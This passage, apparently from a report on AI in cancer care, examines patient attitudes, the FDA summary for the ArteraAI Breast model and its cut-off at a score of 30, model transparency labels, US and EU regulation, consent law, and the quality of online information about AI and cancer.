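Research on patients' attitudes to other kinds of AI in cancer care is also limited. Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published work in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, and only 15 of 1,093 citations met their criteria, according to an abstract in the proceedings of the *40th Annual CAPO Conference*. Those studies concentrated on middle-aged and older patients with prostate, breast or colorectal cancer or melanoma, so they included few people like a 35-year-old woman deciding whether to have chemotherapy.

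### Why people may not do what they say

The men on active surveillance gave AI a median trust rating of 6 out of 10, compared with 8 for their urologists, yet nearly all said they would consider its advice. Chai and colleagues suggest that patients may start using AI before they fully trust it. That could well happen, but the survey recorded only the men's attitudes, including what they said they would do with an imaginary recommendation, and men who consider advice may not follow it.

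Survey respondents can also ask for more information without having to do anything with it, whereas a patient at home has to find the explanation, read it and perhaps face an upsetting number. Some people who sincerely want an explanation will not look at one when they are frightened or tired. Others who told a researcher that they needed only their doctor's word may start searching as soon as a real result arrives.

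Clinicians' opinions have also differed from their decisions in experiments. The radiologists gave lower ratings to advice presented as coming from AI, but showed no sign of using it less. The heart-pump interviewees sensibly asked for information about a model's sources. Some physicians in the myeloma study received this kind of information, learning that the model's training data included nobody like their patient, but most of them did not abandon its survival prediction.

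Circumstances can widen the gap further. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues note that a heavy workload can make people depend on a machine they do not trust. An oncologist may say in a survey that she must be able to explain any model she uses, but then have ten minutes for a patient whose result comes from one she can't explain.

Researchers could ask women, before a genomic test, what they would want to know about it, and compare the answers with what they read. Each woman would get a screen with separate pages on how researchers tested the score, how it works and what side effects to expect, and researchers would record which pages she opens. If most women asked for an explanation but few opened it, removing the page could still be a mistake, since some of the others may have trusted the result partly because they knew they could check it.

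## What labels, laws and public information tell users

A woman who wants to know how researchers tested her score can read only what the developer or a regulator has published. For ArteraAI Breast, a model that analyzes slides and that the FDA cleared in May 2026, anyone can download the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. An oncologist can learn much more from its 28 pages than from a headline about the clearance.

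### The FDA's summary of ArteraAI Breast

The summary defines the intended patients as adults with early, hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative breast cancer and at most three affected lymph nodes, who have had surgery and are candidates for standard adjuvant treatment. This excludes patients with five affected nodes, although OPTIMA included such patients. A laboratory uploads images of the tumour slides with the patient's age, tumour size and nodal status. The oncologist receives a score, a low- or high-risk category, and the risk of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) within five and ten years.

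The FDA describes these risks as rates observed among the patients in the validation study, whom it groups into four bands by score, so they are less specific to an individual patient than they look.

| Category and score | Patients | Distant metastasis within 5 years | Within 10 years | Plausible range at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, under 25 | 463 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.9% |
| Low, 25 to 30 | 364 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% to 6.9% |
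| High, above 30 and under 50 | 341 | 6.6% | 13.1% | 9.2% to 18.6% |
| High, 50 to 68 | 103 | 15.6% | 27.7% | 19.0% to 39.3% |

A woman who scores 30 falls in a band with a ten-year risk of 3.5%, and one who scores 31 falls in a band with a risk of 13.1%, though their tumours are probably much more alike than those two risks are. The developers chose the cut-off so that both categories would be easy to interpret and contain enough patients for later testing, not to mark the risk at which chemotherapy becomes worthwhile. They did not mean "high" as a recommendation for chemotherapy, though an oncologist could read it that way.

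The category can also change when a laboratory scans the same slides again. Three American laboratories scanned slides from 50 tumours on five days each, using two models of scanner. Most tumours got the same category every time, but on one scanner three did not, all with scores near the cut-off. One laboratory rated one of these tumours low risk on all five days, another rated it high risk on all five, and the third gave it both ratings. If chemotherapy cuts the risk of distant metastasis by 30%, it would be expected to lower the risk for a woman with that tumour by about one percentage point based on one laboratory's results and about four based on another's. The FDA's list of what appears in the patient's report does not include a margin of error, so her oncologist might have to infer from a score close to 30 that the category could change if the slide were scanned again.

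Developers trained the model and set its cut-off with data from 11,935 patients in six trials, of whom 997 developed distant metastases. The oldest trial enrolled women between 1981 and 1988, but developers used its data only to set the cut-off. The largest trial supplied only biopsy samples, whereas the product analyzes tissue removed in surgery. Race is missing for about half of the trial patients whose slides were available. Among those with race data, about 5% were Black.

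The validation study covered 1,271 other patients at three American sites, 81% of them at one site. This time the tissue came from surgery, which partly addresses the concern about biopsies. But the FDA gives no separate results for each site, so good performance at the largest could hide poor performance at the others. It also gives no separate results for the 201 patients under 50 or the 207 with affected lymph nodes, so patients in these groups can't find out whether the model worked for people like them.

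Of the 72 patients whose cancer had spread within ten years, the model had rated 15 low risk. Readers have to work out that proportion, about one in five, from the tables. The low-risk group as a whole still had a ten-year risk of 2.8%, so the model was not necessarily wrong about all 15. The result sounds reassuring if a company reports the 2.8% risk, but worrying if it reports that about one in five of the women whose cancer spread had been rated low risk.

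Results by race are available but limited. Among patients rated high risk, 6.4% of African American patients and 20.1% of White patients had a distant metastasis within ten years. The 6.4% figure is based on four metastases among 63 patients and could easily be due to chance, especially since Black women in TAILORx had a higher risk of early recurrence than other women.

The results by treatment are the easiest to misread. In the high-risk group, distant metastasis was more common among patients who had chemotherapy (17.0%) than among those who had only hormone therapy (12.4%). Doctors chose who had chemotherapy, so the difference does not show that the drugs did harm. The FDA describes the model as prognostic, and the summary includes no test of whether the score predicts who benefits from chemotherapy. An oncologist also cannot safely use the high-risk rate in the formula for a patient's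 gain, because the formula requires her risk without chemotherapy and 44% of the high-risk patients had it.

The summary contains no AUC and no independent check of risk calibration. The displayed risks are the rates observed in this study, so only a second group of patients could show whether they hold elsewhere. The summary also does not compare the model with a prediction from age, tumour size and nodal status alone, so a reader cannot tell how much the slides add. The FDA cleared the model as "substantially equivalent" to the company's earlier product for prostate cancer. This kind of clearance does not require a trial showing that patients do better when their doctors use the model.

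### Model Facts on one page

Few oncologists will read 28 pages and do the arithmetic. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians and filled one in for a model that predicts sepsis. The label described what the model predicts and from which data, how well it performed, how to use it, and when not to.

The Model Facts label would improve on the FDA's summary in two ways. It had room for results from the hospital where clinicians would use the model as well as from other sites. An oncologist cannot learn from the FDA's summary how ArteraAI Breast performs on slides from her own laboratory. The label also warned against particular misuses, while the FDA's summary repeats a few general warnings, such as to use the model together with a complete standard evaluation, and refers readers to the product's labelling for the rest. A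 Model Facts label for ArteraAI Breast could warn that the score does not show whether chemotherapy will help and that a result near 30 might change on a second scan.

The writer of a single-page label must also choose whether to print the 2.8% risk in the low-risk group, the 15 missed among 72, or both, and a company would probably prefer the first. An oncologist with only the page could not check that choice. The two documents work best together, with the label for the consultation and the full summary for the hospital staff who decide whether to buy the model.

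### Model cards in health records

The US government briefly required something like Model Facts. A rule finalised in late 2023 required developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with certified electronic health records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says the disclosures included the intended patients and users, known risks, training data and the method of external validation. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called "model cards", to a nutrition label.

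The requirement will soon end. On 28 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a final rule called HTI-5. From 28 December, it removes all the disclosure requirements for decision support and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out.

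Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC proposed the change partly because nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful. The myeloma experiment gives this argument some support, since a warning about the training data often left physicians' choices unchanged, and many could not later describe one of the tests they had read about. But those physicians read the disclosure while deciding about one patient. A hospital committee choosing software has more time, and can reject a model that developers never tested on patients like the hospital's own. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals have an interest in making developers do this work, but they would also use the result when buying software.

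The loss matters less for some cancer tools than for others, because the rule covered only tools that came with a certified record system. ArteraAI Breast runs through its maker's own web portal, so it would probably have been exempt. The loss is more likely to affect a model that is built into the record system itself and predicts death or the side effects of chemotherapy. Certified systems supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals when the original rule came out, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

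### When a clinician can review the basis

American law exempts some software for clinicians from FDA regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
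- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, guidelines or published studies.
- It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It allows her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

ArteraAI Breast fails the first condition because it analyses images of slides. A survival calculator might meet all four if only clinicians used it and they typed in the patient's details.

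For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because clinicians have too little time for a review. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason. Decisions about adjuvant chemotherapy allow more time.

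One of the FDA's examples, close to a treatment recommender for cancer, is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It passes because the oncologist can see how the developers selected the studies, read the full reports, and find out how strong each study is, which ones best match the patient, and why the drugs appear in that order. A similar program for depression fails because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies. Watson for Oncology would have struggled to meet this standard because users could not inspect the New York doctors' preferences behind its advice.

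Another failing example is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. They give the clinician a summary of its performance but do not say how the cases were distributed across sites, ethnic groups and breast density, whether they kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA thus wants information about both the sources of the data and how the software applied its logic to the individual patient.

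Software that names a single treatment normally fails the third condition. But under the revised guidance, the FDA will not enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy should not cover a program that recommends chemotherapy for the 68-year-old, because accepting and declining it are both reasonable for her. A program that listed both choices with their likely outcomes would be more likely to qualify for the exemption.

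The fourth condition depends on what a developer provides and intends, which is much easier to establish than what clinicians do with it. The chemotherapy example assumes an oncologist has enough time and training to assess the clinical studies. In a busy clinic, she may look only at the first drug on the list. The FDA recognises part of the problem and advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant facts first. It also notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information. It does not require evidence that clinicians overrule the software when it is wrong.

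The exemption also means that clinicians may be able to inspect the basis for a tool's advice or have a regulator's review of the tool, but not necessarily both. The FDA examined data on ArteraAI Breast, but its summary doesn't mention any explanation of individual results in the patient's report. The chemotherapy program would come with its sources, but the FDA would not have to check whether its rankings were good. An oncologist needs to know whether the FDA has reviewed her tool, because if it hasn't, she may be the first person outside the company to test its advice.

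Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the revision for not addressing consumer tools. The guidance does state that software giving treatment recommendations to patients counts as a device, and it refers readers to older policies. But whether a product counts as a device depends on what it is for, and a company can present its chatbot as a general assistant that is not for medical advice. The guidance does little to clarify that company's responsibilities to a woman who asks the chatbot whether to skip chemotherapy.

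### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Article 13 requires the developer to give hospitals and other users instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance in particular groups and the data used to develop and test it. A hospital could use that provision to ask for the results in women under 50 that are missing from the FDA's summary of ArteraAI Breast.

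Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Overseers need the power to overrule a system, but that may not be enough. The radiotherapy physicians could change the bladder outlines, yet they only partly corrected them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A law amending the Act entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals depend on the instructions that medical device law requires and whatever else they can negotiate.

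Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI, but most cancer patients will probably be unable to use it. The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that triage emergency patients, but a model that reads tumour slides is classed as high-risk under the Act's separate provisions for medical devices. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is also limited to Annex III systems. A European refused a loan because of an algorithm may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose oncologist used one to advise against chemotherapy.

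Where the right does apply, the person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. For the 68-year-old, the answer might be that the algorithm estimated her survival, her oncologist thought the estimate reasonable, and nobody included nerve damage in the calculation.

### Telling patients about the algorithm

Consent law generally requires doctors to discuss a treatment's important risks, likely benefits and reasonable alternatives, but not usually to describe every source they consulted. In 2020 the legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded that American doctrine would generally not require a doctor to tell a patient that AI had contributed to a recommendation. The standard differs by state. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under the reasonable-patient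 standard, a patient could argue that she needed to know about an algorithm if, for example, nobody had tested it on women her age.

In the UK, the Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The 68-year-old's oncologist therefore has to discuss nerve damage, especially if the patient has said she fears it. The judgment concerned the risks of treatment and its alternatives, and it is much less certain whether it extends to the tools doctors use to form their advice.

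Some American states have passed laws specifically on telling patients about AI. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment, to tell their patients. California requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI has written for patients, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. Most of the American oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues would go further than the general law and ask for patients' consent.

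It is easy to require doctors to tell patients that they used AI, and to prove that they did, but this gives a patient little to act on. A sentence in an admission form would probably satisfy a simple duty to notify her. She could decide better if her oncologist told her that the estimate came from a model tested mainly on women over 50 at one hospital, and that the estimate left out side effects. A doctor who properly discusses the benefits, risks and uncertainty may have to mention the algorithm anyway, to explain where the uncertainty comes from.

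### What a web search finds

A patient whose oncologist never mentions AI may look it up herself. Pearl Subramanian, Henry Litt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied what she would find, and presented the results at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). According to Penn Medicine's *Major gaps in online info for patients about AI and cancer* (2026), they screened the first 320 web pages and videos from Google and YouTube searches on cancer and AI. Removing irrelevant items and those meant for specialists left 52 pages and 29 videos.

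Only 17 of the pages (33%) were of high quality by a standard measure of consumer health information, and about eight (15%) mentioned that AI can invent answers. The pages' median reading level was that of a college student, while American medical bodies recommend writing health information for readers aged about 11 to 14. Published counts of the high-quality videos conflict, with Penn Medicine reporting seven and Consultant360, a medical news site, reporting 11.

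Many of the pages that discussed safety described how hospitals use AI but did not mention the risks to a patient who uses a chatbot alone. She might read that doctors check the output of AI in cancer care, which is often true in a hospital, and wrongly assume that someone also checks a chatbot's answer when she asks about numbness in her fingers during chemotherapy.

The researchers assessed the pages but did not test what readers understood. A frightened patient could misunderstand a high-quality page, and a nurse could correct what a patient learned from a poor one. The reading level suggests, however, that many patients would struggle with even the accurate pages. Search results also change, and patients who ask a chatbot about the reliability of chatbots may never see these pages.

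Even a page that warns about AI errors can be hard to use. The American Cancer Society's *How to Find Cancer Information You Can Trust* warns that generative AI can make up information that sounds true. It cites a review in which systems without safeguards gave false answers about half the time or more. The Regulatory Review cites estimates of 8 to 20% for clinical AI. A woman who asks a current chatbot about a genomic score of 22 cannot tell from either figure how likely its answer is to be wrong.
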